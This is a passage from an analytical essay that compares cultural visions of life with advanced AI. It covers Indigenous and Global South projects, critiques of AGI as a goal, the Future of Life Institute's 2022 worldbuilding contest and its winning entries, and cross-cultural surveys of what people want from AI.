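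In Lewis's gentler "Quartet", a child grows up with three AIs, worn as jewellery made of kukui nuts, and the four make decisions together. One AI puts love of the land, responsibility and family first, and another perceives the world as constant flow, an idea from the Blackfoot language. The third, modelled on an octopus, translates between them. These AIs may well count as AGI, but Lewis doesn't describe the economy or government around them.

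The UNDP scenario *Hope for resilient and connected communities* takes place much closer to the present. Its Nadi Pintar Centre trains AI on local heritage and modern school curricula. Young farmers learn to use AI to improve their harvests, new entrepreneurs start small mobile businesses, and workshops teach people to recognise false stories online. In a speech at the opening, a young mentor describes adults who can't afford the traditional milestones of adulthood.

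The scenario names no author or participants, so a reader can't tell whether it describes young people's hopes or what an agency imagines they hope for. It resembles a report on a successful aid programme, including the suggestion that other cities could copy it. The objection about who convenes and pays for these projects applies most strongly here. But many young people do want better harvests and their own businesses, and those hopes aren't foreign just because an aid agency takes an interest in them.

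The Digital Narratives Studio at the Chinese University of Hong Kong has a different criticism, that storytelling projects usually either use a technology or criticise it without questioning the conditions that produced it. The studio compares this to asking how to "de-weaponise a gun" without changing the world around it. Nadi Pintar fits the description, because nobody there considers doing without AI. *Reimagining Technologies* describes the studio's own projects, which bring together people from different parts of the Global South to start again from "What if...?"

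An organiser's instructions can shape a project's visions as much as its funder does. Digital Asia Hub's *Drones and Dreams* came out of a two-day workshop in December 2018, where the organisers asked for fiction instead of policy. The collection includes an app that eats dreams, a cryptocurrency for the dead and self-driving vehicles that work on Vedic principles. This project also had an outside funder, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *A speculative story sprint collection* (2021).

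### Refusing AGI as a goal

An article from the Global Center on AI Governance, written for its African Observatory on Responsible AI, questions whether Africa should want AGI at all. After the Second World War, President Harry Truman called much of the world underdeveloped and prescribed more production and more Western technology. The article first argues that the resulting development projects left Africans dependent on the West while resources kept flowing out of the continent. It cites the cybernetician Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does, whatever its designers intended. In this view, AGI would be the next technology brought in from outside to cure Africa's supposed deficiencies.

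The second argument is that the problem for Africans is less exclusion from AI than having a disproportionate share of its worst jobs. Children in Congo mine minerals for digital devices, and workers in Kenya moderate content. More powerful AI built in the same way would depend on the same exploitation.

The third argument is that the meaning of intelligence varies between cultures. In Zambia, for example, the concept includes social responsibility as well as mental ability, so a machine that surpassed humans only in mental ability could still be unintelligent by that standard. Researchers have found that language models perform most like people from rich, Western, educated societies.

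Lewis and colleagues object to AGI on similar grounds. A well-known definition by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Lewis and colleagues argue that this treats intelligence as the property of a separate agent and neglects the relationships that make it possible. They also trace the definition to a 1994 newspaper statement on IQ that compared the average scores of racial groups. The objection about relationships is stronger, because Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention race and could be useful whatever its origins.

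The argument from labour is the strongest of the three. Beer's principle applies to good effects as well as bad ones, and child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa has more than halved since 1990, partly because of vaccines and other technology from abroad. A different definition of intelligence wouldn't protect anyone's job either. If machines can do nearly all intellectual work, they will affect an accountant in Lusaka however people there define intelligence.

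The article also describes AGI as existing mainly in imagination and discourse. Given the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, that is a poor reason to put off planning for it. If AGI does arrive soon, the question of who does the work and who benefits becomes more urgent.

The article acknowledges disagreement among Africans. It cites Sally Matthews, who argues that critics of development must consider people who want materially comfortable lives. It also describes widespread anxiety that AI will be another technological revolution that bypasses the continent. Dismissing the wish for a refrigerator or a salary as Western would mean deciding for other people what they should want, which the article accuses development agencies of doing.

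Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign office funded the article's series. Northern funders can therefore pay for an attack on the idea of development itself, though the article doesn't criticise any of their own programmes.

### Comparing them with the Californian scenarios

None of these sources explains how a society would work after AGI. The work by UNDP and Digital Futures Lab is limited to near-term AI. Abundant Intelligences and the Global Center dispute the idea of intelligence on which AGI is based, although Abundant Intelligences also builds practical tools. The position paper includes both tools for the present and stories about much more capable machines.

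| Question | AI as kin | "Dreams of Kuanoʻo" | Abundant Intelligences | Nadi Pintar | Global Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts? | People, land, future generations and perhaps machines | Hawaiians and their language | Indigenous communities, then everyone | Young adults and their community | Africans and the natural world |
| How do people get what they need? | Through mutual obligations, in no particular economy | Visitors' fees are the only income shown | From land that communities care for, with help from AI | Farming and small businesses | Through fair work, in no particular economy |
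| Who governs? | Each community, by its own protocols | A monarchy, with AI enforcement | Communities control their own data | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who is missing or only receives help? | Companies that own the models | Residents who aren't Hawaiian | Communities that won't share their knowledge | Whoever owns the AI | African governments |

The two texts are hard to compare because their time horizons differ. Nadi Pintar includes jobs but no basic income, while *AI 2027* includes few jobs and a basic income. This is weak evidence of a difference between Asian and American values, since one text is about learning to use AI and the other is about machines that can replace nearly everyone. An American counterpart to Nadi Pintar would be a brochure for a job-training programme, and the two might look much alike.

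Local needs help explain the focus on the near term. Whaanga notes in the position paper that at least half of the world's languages may be dying by the end of the century, and fears that AI will speed up the loss. A community with few remaining speakers has good reason to build a language app before it turns to questions about superintelligence. In *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, Schneider and Yu (2025) encourage researchers to treat the region as a source of alternative futures, and these futures need not include AGI.

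Asking people everywhere to describe life after AGI would remove the difference in time horizon, but it would also exclude some of the disagreement. Many of Pechawis's dinner guests might reject the premise, and they would have had to either accept it or decline to take part.

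## A worldbuilding contest with entrants from 44 countries

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology and was co-founded by Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, asked people anywhere in the world to describe a good future after AGI. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries. All the teams started from the same premise and answered the same questions, so their worlds are easier to compare than works as different as a Californian essay and a comic story about a restored Hawaiian kingdom.

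The Future of Life Institute required each team to fill in a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic, such as "GDP rises by 25%", for every year. Each team also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045, and answered 14 questions, most in under 250 words. Teams also had to submit a picture, a video, a piece of music or some other work without text. Entries closed on 15 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so few entrants had talked to a capable AI.

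Jones explained in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (2022) that reviewers screened the entries and passed the best ones to a panel of judges. The judges picked 20 finalists from 144 teams, and the public had a month to comment on them. The judges took these comments into account in the final ranking. The institute offered 18 regular prizes, from $20,000 down to $1,000. Nearly every finalist could expect a prize, so becoming a finalist mattered more than the ranking.

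### What the organisers decided in advance

The institute gave entrants a starting scenario set in 2045, in which AGI has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China have kept "a steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium", while India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players. There has been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looks bright.

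Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova of the Future of Life Institute said in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that they wanted AI to be the one great change, so they kept the rest of the world roughly as it was. Aguirre said the contest's world would have neither a world government nor a "million different balkanized, decentralized powers." Yelizarova thought hopeful futures were harder to imagine than bad ones because the writer needs answers to unsolved problems.

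An entrant who wrote about a thriving Africa was following these rules, so a reader can't learn anything about either group of writers from the contrast with *AI 2027*, where Africa becomes irrelevant. The same is true of peace and of the survival of the American, European and Chinese governments.

The contest's questions required every team to explain who makes national decisions in the United States, the European Union and China. Teams also had to say which rights in the United Nations declaration were enjoyed more or less than in 2022, both by Americans and by people in a second country of the team's choice. A team from Bolivia therefore had to write about American rights, while a team from Ohio could choose Canada as its second country and never write about a poor country's politics.

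The institute made it hard for entrants to ignore poor people altogether. It asked them whether wealth had become more or less equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It also asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%. Altman and Andreessen chose their own topics and gave no such figures. If the entries describe more redistribution than the Californian essays do, the institute's questions are part of the reason.

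Judging a future by GDP, life expectancy and legal rights also reflects particular priorities. None of the 14 questions was about whether a language survives or what people owe to the land, both of which mattered to participants in the Honolulu workshops. A team could have raised these subjects on its own initiative, for instance under the question about how people find fulfilment.

The sharpest criticism came from the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute announced the contest, and was about plausibility rather than culture. One reader expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and concluded that no plausible story could follow the rules. Another compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and masks more effective, and a government that relied on those stories would have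 planned badly. One of the organisers replied that they wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". The organiser cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast was then about a 20% chance that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years, which made the premise unlikely but possible.

People who found the contest's premise absurd had a reason not to enter. They would include believers in a very fast takeoff, many of whom live in the Bay Area, and people who reject AGI as a goal. The contest probably attracted people with moderate views, which would make the entries more alike than the views of people in those 44 countries.

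For a later contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for creative work on the risks of superintelligence and received more than 180 submissions. Because the institute had changed the brief, the less hopeful winning entries are not evidence that the public had lost hope since 2022.

### Eight worlds

The Future of Life Institute interviewed the makers of eight winning worlds for its podcast series *Imagine A World* (2023). The show notes briefly describe each world and list where some, but not all, of the makers are based.

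| World and prize | Authors' base | Economy | Government | Whose good counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To Light", first | Auckland, New Zealand | Nearly equal shares of all resources, free medicine | Countries cooperate, and AI is tested before release | Every human, free to become anything |
| "Core Central", second | Cambridge, England | Little need to work | A network of AI "Cores", with a UN agency as a check | Humanity, in many cultures |
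| "Peace Through Prophecy", second | Not given | Countries compete to grow | Prediction markets and delegated voting | Close communities, later AIs too |
| "Crossing Points", second | Mostly Bristol, England | Machines do most manual work | Strict regulation of AGI | People whom designers overlook |
| "AI for the People", third | Not given; American careers | People can sell their data | Lawmaking committees drawn by lot | Humans, animals, AIs and the environment |
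| "Hall of Mirrors", third | London, for one author | Better living standards, lasting inequality | States that survive mostly in appearance | People inside separate media bubbles |
| "Computing Counsel", third | Not given | Companies pass rivals' wealth to their own customers | Little described | Individuals and their close circles |
| "Digital Nations", not given | Kenya | Digital nations provide health and social benefits | Nations that people join from anywhere | Humans and "digital persons" |

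The reported prizes don't quite match the contest rules. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, congratulates Mako Yass, who wrote "To Light", as the overall winner. Several researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge worked on "Core Central", and the centre confirms in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that this world won a second prize. The podcast notes list two other worlds in second place, which would make three second prizes, but the rules provided for only two. One first prize, two second prizes and five third prizes would make eight winners. "Digital Nations" therefore probably took a third prize, and the institute either added a second prize or misdescribed one of the worlds.

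Very little in the table resembles libertarian governance. In "To Light", every person owns a share of everything, and drones shaped like doves deliver a pill that cures most diseases. "AI for the People" replaces some politicians with citizens drawn by lot, and one of its makers, Micah White, helped start the Occupy Wall Street protests. "Computing Counsel" comes closest to a market utopia, with competition between companies eventually enriching their customers.

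Nearly all the worlds have new forms of government, partly because the institute had asked each team for "a new social institution". The two entries that stretched the rules are more telling. Aguirre had excluded both a world government and a scattering of small powers, but "Core Central" moves the world beyond nation states towards a single system, and "Digital Nations" moves it towards many overlapping ones. Both were among the winners, so the judges evidently didn't enforce the rules strictly.

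The Cambridge team gave the most thought to cultural bias. In its world, a supercomputer under an unclaimed part of Antarctica directs continental and regional Cores, which most people rarely notice. Friendlier AIs called Avatars work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. An AI founded a new United Nations agency, which employs humans and Avatars to make sure the central Core takes account of "a multitude of values and cultures". The people of those cultures have a say through officials, and it isn't clear that they could switch the system off.

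Concern for relationships is common in the eight worlds, regardless of where their authors live. "Peace Through Prophecy" aims for more intimate communities. In "Computing Counsel", social networks become smaller and closer, and some people refuse AI tools for religious reasons. "AI for the People" goes further, as a breakthrough in talking to animals leads people to reconsider their place in nature. Its three makers came to this idea through American universities and protest, and it is close to the wider circle of kin that Lewis and colleagues propose.

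For each episode, the institute lists works and ideas that came up in conversation, and these lists suggest that people in Auckland, Cambridge and Nairobi had been reading some of the same books. Banks's Culture novels appear under both "Core Central" and "Digital Nations". Tegmark's own *Life 3.0* appears under "AI for the People", a book that Robin Hanson co-wrote under "To Light", and an essay by Scott Alexander on "universal culture" under "Computing Counsel". So five of the eight lists include something by an author of one of the twelve best-known scenarios. The lists also include Neo-Confucianism, Japanese Noh masks and the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang. A work that comes up in an interview may have had no effect on an entry written a year earlier.

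### Nairobi and Portland

For *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum wrote to two of the contest's finalists, a team of three in Nairobi, Kenya, and Rebecca Rapple, who entered alone from Portland, Oregon. The Nairobi team's entry valued individual choice and Rapple's valued community, the reverse of the stereotype about Africans and Americans.

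The Nairobi team consisted of Conrad Whitaker, who advises start-ups, Dexter Findley, who works in humanitarian aid, and Tracey Kamande, a founder of a platform that teaches science to schoolchildren. They didn't expect today's machine learning to lead to AGI. In their entry, "Digital Nations", AGI comes from new hardware that combines memory with processing and copies the structure of the human brain. The resulting "digital persons" grow up much like babies, in nurseries where humans give them constant, kind attention. By 2045 there are more than a thousand of them.

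Many people in this world belong to digital nations, which they can join from anywhere and which provide health care and other benefits. Some digital persons start their own nations. The team told IEEE Spectrum that it wanted a future "strong on freedoms and rights for both humans and AGIs". It also thought that an artificial person could mature only where people were free to propose and criticise ideas. This resembles the account of scientific progress given by Karl Popper, a Viennese philosopher who spent most of his career in London.

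In Rapple's world, a single AGI called TAI is connected to nearly every human brain. People earn the main currency, Contribucks, by doing things that benefit society, and the money loses value over time, so hoarding it is pointless. People regularly plug into COMMUNITAS, an "ecstatic group experience" in which they share one another's sensations through TAI. Humans don't directly control TAI, but they trust her because she has said "she loves every soul". Rapple told the magazine that a good relationship with AI has to make people better "to ourselves, our neighbors, our planet".

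The two worlds differ on whose good counts. The Nairobi team protects each person, human or digital, from interference, while Rapple emphasizes what people become together. They also differ on how people get what they need. A digital nation provides services to its members, as a state or a club does. Contribucks reward good conduct, like the Moola in *AI 2041*. TAI presumably judges which conduct is good, since it designed the currency and can see into nearly every mind. In this role, TAI resembles a friendlier Kuanoʻo. But the visitor to Running Wolf's Hawaiʻi could take off the headset at the end of his holiday, and people under TAI seem to have no similar way out.

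On government, "Digital Nations" is the closer of the two to Silicon Valley. Its members can leave a nation they dislike without selling a house or moving away from an elderly parent, which removes one of the usual objections to the freedom to leave. The Future of Life Institute's notes for the episode list *The Network State*, a book in which the American technology investor Balaji Srinivasan argues that online communities should buy land together and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. That reference alone doesn't prove that the Nairobi team took the idea from him, since the book came out in July 2022, after the contest had closed. Srinivasan had published the idea earlier, however, so the team may well have known it.

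They had their own reasons to like it. The holder of a Kenyan passport needs a visa for many countries that an American can simply visit, so a nation without borders has obvious appeal in Nairobi. The institute's notes also connect the idea to climate change. Tuvalu, a Pacific state that rising seas may cover, announced that it would recreate itself online. The team had written the same thing into its timeline some months earlier. The same institution can serve both Tuvalu's aim of keeping a people together after losing its land and Srinivasan's aim of getting people to leave states that don't suit them.

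Rapple's world also has precedents on the American West Coast. Barbrook and Cameron traced the Californian Ideology partly to the hippies, who would have found Rapple's mass ecstasy, sharing and suspicion of hoarded money familiar. If both entries are Californian, the Nairobi team took up the ideal of freedom and Rapple that of love. The name COMMUNITAS is a Latin word that the anthropologist Victor Turner made famous as a term for the fellowship people feel during rituals. He developed the idea partly from his fieldwork among the Ndembu of Zambia. Rapple may not have had him in mind, but ideas about community have travelled from Africa to America as well as from America to Africa.

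The two entries are limited evidence about culture. The podcast notes record that all three members of the Nairobi team lived in Kenya when they wrote their entry, and that Findley later moved to Britain, but not where any of them grew up. Advising start-ups and working for aid agencies are international jobs, often done in English, and a start-up adviser in Nairobi may have more in common with one in San Francisco than with a Kenyan tea farmer. Rapple is only one person, and IEEE Spectrum picked these two finalists because their visions were so different, which makes a striking contrast less surprising.

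The pair refutes any strict rule that Africans imagine communal futures and Americans imagine individualist ones, because it provides a counterexample on each side. Kenyans could still lean towards community on average.

### Prediction markets across Africa

The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes new technologies, later ran a similar contest, also about 2045. Its *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* introduces the winning entry, "Cities of Orare", in which AI-powered prediction markets spread across Africa. In a prediction market people bet on future events, and the price of a bet is an estimate of the event's likelihood. If a bet that pays a dollar when a new clinic reduces deaths trades at 80 cents, the estimated chance is about 80%. In the entry these markets, called Orare, pool what people know, strengthen liberal democracy and help to decentralise government.

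Africans are portrayed much more favourably here than in Amodei's essay or *AI 2027*. They adopt prediction markets and run them without needing aid. But prediction markets are a favourite of the community around LessWrong and effective altruism. Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, has argued for decades that governments should use them to choose policies, and "Peace Through Prophecy" is also built on them. An African setting can therefore come with an American theory of government. Still, a writer in Accra might have chosen prediction markets on their merits, and they could be useful in a country where official statistics are poor.

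The result is also not independent confirmation of the earlier contest. Aguirre and Yelizarova had appeared with the Foresight Institute in April 2022 to discuss that contest, and the two organisations share much of their audience. Both contests asked for hopeful visions of 2045. Foresight Institute's second prize went to "Rising Choir", in which AI and robots have become part of everyday life, a vision that would fit in Altman's essays or China's AI Plus plan.

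### From 144 entries to eight

The institute ran its contest to get people to think more positively about the future, not to study culture. It also hoped for policy ideas, new collaborators and better ways of explaining its work. It had already got one idea from an exercise at a 2019 meeting, where some 40 or 50 people imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer must. Aguirre said that two published papers came out of that exercise. The assistant would be "acting just for you", which protects people from companies but also assumes that each person is an independent self.

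People chose whether to enter, and many already knew the organiser. One entrant, Julian Dreiman, told the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, in *Former Hackworth Fellow Envisions the Future of AI*, that the institute "really has a lot of sway as a think tank". Among the winners, the Cambridge researchers study AI and extinction risk professionally. Michael Vassar, who led the "Hall of Mirrors" team, once ran the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jackson Wagner of "Peace Through Prophecy" writes on the Effective Altruism Forum and published a guide to the other finalists there. The presence of the Bristol academics, the Nairobi team and a founder of Occupy suggests that the institute also reached people outside its usual circle, though mostly those with degrees and spare time.

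Language narrowed the field further. The institute published its rules and questions in English, and it takes skill to explain in a second language, in under 250 words, how the world avoided an AI arms race. Several forum readers who could write said that the compulsory artwork put them off. The prizes may have widened the field, since $1,000 is roughly half a year's average income in Kenya and less than a month's rent in San Francisco.

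The 44 countries are also weaker evidence of variety than they seem. The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, entered a team that included the chairs of its branches in Bolivia and Venezuela and whose members have worked together on forecasts for years. A team like that can add several countries to the total while producing only one world. An even spread would have given each country about three teams, and the real spread was surely less even. Three entries are too few to separate a country's influence from that of the individuals who happened to enter. For example, two British university teams won second prizes, one for a world with a supercomputer that coordinates the whole planet and the other for a world with families in Indonesia and Americans who reject technology.

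The judges' own preferences also matter. They were looking for plausible, hopeful worlds, and people find a future plausible when it fits what they already believe. A panel that has read Banks and Hanson may recognise a prediction market as a serious proposal but treat an economy based on obligations between kin as a fable. Nobody can tell from the winners whether this happened. The 124 entries that missed the final would be better evidence, especially if someone read them without knowing who wrote them and then checked whether entries from the same country resembled one another more than entries from different countries.

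## Surveys of the AI futures people want in different cultures

With a survey, unlike the worldbuilding contest, researchers can ask hundreds of people in each country the same questions, including people who would never write a story. But respondents can't describe a whole society by ticking boxes, and most survey questions are about AI much like today's, so the answers are indirect evidence of what people want after AGI.

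### The self and its surroundings

The independent and interdependent models of the self differ over where influence comes from. In the independent model, a person changes her mostly passive surroundings to suit her own goals and feelings. In the interdependent model, other people and the surroundings act on her, and she tries to understand what they require and adjust to it. For example, an employee who dislikes how her team works would ask for a change under the first model, while under the second she would find out what her colleagues expect and adapt.

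The two models describe tendencies, and many people use both. Earlier research found that European Americans lean towards the independent model and Chinese people towards the interdependent one, while African Americans draw on both. Regions within China also differ.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied these models to AI. If AI is part of people's surroundings, those with an independent view would probably want to control it and keep it in the background. Those with an interdependent view already expect their surroundings to influence them, so they would be more likely to accept an AI with a will of its own and to want a connection with it.

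The researchers first checked that the groups differed as expected. They showed 373 people seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows showing how strongly each influenced the other, and asked which picture was ideal. On a scale where 7 meant the person strongly influences the environment, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 4, so the groups differ in degree.

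### Control and connection

The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six future AI systems, chosen at random. The systems were for running a home, managing health, helping a team, teaching, protecting wildlife or finding faults on an assembly line. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for people to control this AI and to feel connected with it.

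European Americans rated control 4.21 on average and Chinese respondents rated it 3.72, a gap of 0.49 points. The gap on connection was larger, at 1.20 points, with Chinese respondents averaging 3.81 and European Americans 2.61. Chinese respondents still considered control important and rated it almost as highly as connection.

Respondents also chose one description of their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. Ge and colleagues scored each choice as 1 or 2, so the averages convert to percentages.

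| Share who wanted an AI that... | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| has a body or other tangible form | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
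| acts spontaneously | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The researchers measured the size of these differences with eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers associated with their group. It was .05 for control, .17 for connection and .33 for the nine choices together. So 95% of the variation in ratings of control was within groups. Judging by the averages and the spread of the ratings, a randomly chosen European American would rate control higher than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 65 times in 100, if ties are split evenly, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The Chinese respondent would rate connection higher about 80 times in 100.

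The samples also differed in ways other than culture. The Chinese respondents were 32 years old on average and the European Americans 40, and 70% of the Chinese respondents were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The Chinese respondents also ranked higher on their own country's income scale and were slightly less familiar with AI. Adjusting for all four factors barely changed the gaps, which became 0.44 points for control and 1.25 for connection. A habit of picking high numbers can't explain the results either, because the Chinese ratings were lower on one question and higher on the other.

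Other differences between the groups are harder to rule out. The respondents came from online survey panels, and the researchers didn't adjust for education. The Chinese respondents answered in Chinese, and "connection" may not mean quite the same thing in both languages. Comparing the two American groups avoids the language problem. African Americans rated connection 0.53 points higher than European Americans did, and the two groups showed no clear difference on control. The wish for a more sociable AI therefore also varies within one country and one language.

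The evidence for these differences is stronger than the evidence that the two models of the self explain them. The researchers tested the models on one group of people and asked another group about AI, so nobody knows whether the respondents who wanted connection were the ones with a more interdependent view of themselves. Films could also explain the pattern. Ge and colleagues contrast *The Terminator* with *Sayonara*, a Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman, and people who grew up with friendlier robots on screen may like robots more.

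The six applications are also modest, and someone who wants a tutor with feelings may not want a superintelligence with feelings. The study has no questions about income or government. It is most relevant to the personal assistants that appear in many scenarios. The adviser on everyone's phone in *AI 2027* is closer to the European American ideal, while the companionship in China's AI Plus plan is closer to the Chinese one.

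### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages with people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into one main category.

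| Hope | What it includes | Share | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | Less routine work, more skilled work | 18.8% | Common nearly everywhere |
| Personal transformation | Growth, health, emotional support | 13.7% | East Asia (19%) |
| Life management | Schedules, chores, mental load | 13.5% | North America, Oceania |
| Time freedom | Time for family, friends and rest | 11.1% | None given |
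| Financial independence | Income and security | 9.7% | East Asia (15%) |
| Societal transformation | Curing disease, reducing poverty | 9.4% | None given |
| Entrepreneurship | Starting and growing a business | 8.7% | Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South and Central Asia |
| Learning and growth | Skills and personal teaching | 8.4% | Central Asia (14%), South Asia (13%) |
| Creative expression | Art, games, music, books | 5.6% | None given |

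Eight of the nine categories are about improving the respondent's own life, but this is weaker evidence for the independent self than it looks, because the question asked what AI would do "for you" and so invited a personal wish. The category names can also obscure the fact that an answer involves other people. In East Asia, respondents often wanted financial independence to meet family obligations, and one Korean user wanted money to care for parents in retirement. A Colombian office worker who praised AI for efficiency had used the time it saved to cook with their mother.

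Some of the regional pattern seems to come from money more than culture. Africa, Latin America and Central Asia share little culture, but capital is hard to raise in all three, and users there described AI as a way to start a business without funding or staff. An entrepreneur in Uganda said getting funding was very difficult for someone from Africa. People in South Asia who wanted AI for learning mentioned teacher shortages and the cost of tutors.

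Wealth also predicts how people feel about AI overall. About 36% of interviewees in Western Europe were not positive on balance, compared with 24% in sub-Saharan Africa. The figure was 34.5% in both North America and East Asia, which psychologists usually treat as opposites. Concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of a person's attitude, and it was more common in rich regions.

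East Asians did worry about different things, however. Only 12% mentioned weak governance of AI, compared with 18% of North Americans, and just 7% mentioned surveillance and privacy, the lowest share of any region. They worried more than average about losing the ability to think for themselves (18%) and losing meaning (13%). Income can't easily explain these differences between rich regions, so culture is a more plausible explanation here, along with politics and news coverage.

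The interviews can't directly test the results of Ge and colleagues, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China. The roughly 10,000 East Asian interviewees were probably mostly in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Nearly half of all interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe, while about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa and fewer than 500 in Central Asia.

A larger problem is that the interviewees had chosen to use one company's product, and that product then interviewed them about AI. The same model classified their answers. The interviewer also asked for hopes first and then for developments that would conflict with them, which Anthropic acknowledges may have encouraged positive answers. About 65% of interviewees in North America were positive on balance. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in June 2026, only 9% were more excited than concerned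 about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 37% felt both equally. The two questions differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Religion and family in thirteen countries

*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025, including people who don't use AI. The survey, by Google researchers, asked how AI should depict people's cultures. That is a narrower subject than the future people want, but the answers show what respondents would want a picture of their society to include.

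From a list of 19 identities, respondents picked the three that mattered most when they thought about culture. Religion or tradition came first overall, chosen by 48%, and was among the leading answers in every country. By contrast, Amodei's essay barely mentions religion, and Banks's fictional Culture has outgrown it.

The answers about family contradict the usual contrast between an individualist West and a collectivist East. Americans were the most likely to choose family, at 48%, and people in Japan and Indonesia were the least likely, at 18%. This doesn't mean that Japanese people care less about their relatives, since respondents could choose only three identities and may not think of family as part of culture. But the American figure is a reason to doubt that American scenarios leave out parents and grandparents because Americans don't value them.

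Many respondents also said that AI tools should never represent certain aspects of their culture, from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. The share was 41% in Italy and 32% in the United States, so it doesn't simply fall as countries get richer. The aspects they named were prayers in Nigeria, libations to ancestors in Cameroon, and "spiritual and historical matters" in the United States. Like the refusers in the scenarios, these people want limits on AI, but most would restrict particular uses rather than reject the technology as a whole.

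The samples make it hard to separate the effects of country and age. Everyone in the Nigerian sample was under 35, while more than 60% of the Germans were older, and weighting can't make up for age groups that are missing altogether. In Nigeria 48% said they were quite familiar with generative AI, twice the American share, perhaps partly because the sample was so young. Age can't be the whole explanation, because 80% of the Japanese sample was also under 35 and only 9% said they were quite familiar with it. The Cameroonian sample was also small, with 56 respondents.

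### What the American public wants

Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and weighted the results to match the population. Asked to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer, 36% chose helping people with disabilities, and 23% chose making life easier in general. Therapy and relief from loneliness ranked lowest, which is consistent with the European American preference for distance from AI.

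These hopes are much less personal than those of the Claude users, who had been asked what AI could do for them. They are also closer to the cures Amodei describes than to Altman's "better stuff".

Most Americans (71%) wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, as did 68% of Republicans. When choosing their top three ways to make AI serve humanity from a list, 47% included holding companies legally liable for harm, and 44% included putting safety before growth. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops, while 43% trusted independent experts. These results make it hard to describe Andreessen's preference for light regulation as an American cultural default, even though it has a long history in Silicon Valley.

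| Question | Ge and colleagues | Claude users | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts? | The user's, for some in a relationship with AI | Mostly the respondent's own, as the question invited | Sick and disabled people first |
| How do people get what they need? | Not asked | Better work, new businesses, saved time | Through jobs, which 64% fear AI will take |
| Who governs? | People control AI, with more autonomy for it in the Chinese ideal | Not asked, but 15% worried about weak governance | Government has a role; few trust companies to decide |
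| Who is missing or only receives help? | People outside the United States and China | People who don't use Claude | People outside the United States |

Greater exposure to AI does not always come with greater worry about jobs. Anthropic suggested that users in poorer regions worry less about jobs because AI may not yet have entered their daily work. But among Americans, 54% of those who used AI at work every day feared job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Daily users may have learned where AI fails, or confident people may be quicker to adopt it, and a survey taken at one time can't establish which explanation is right. Worry also rose with education, and was nearly 10 points higher among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those who had gone no further than high school.

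### Distance from the industry

Anthropic's staff expect much more of AI by 2030 than the American public does. In August 2026 the company asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

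Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers concluded that the groups had different experiences of AI, but probably not different theories of the labour market. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

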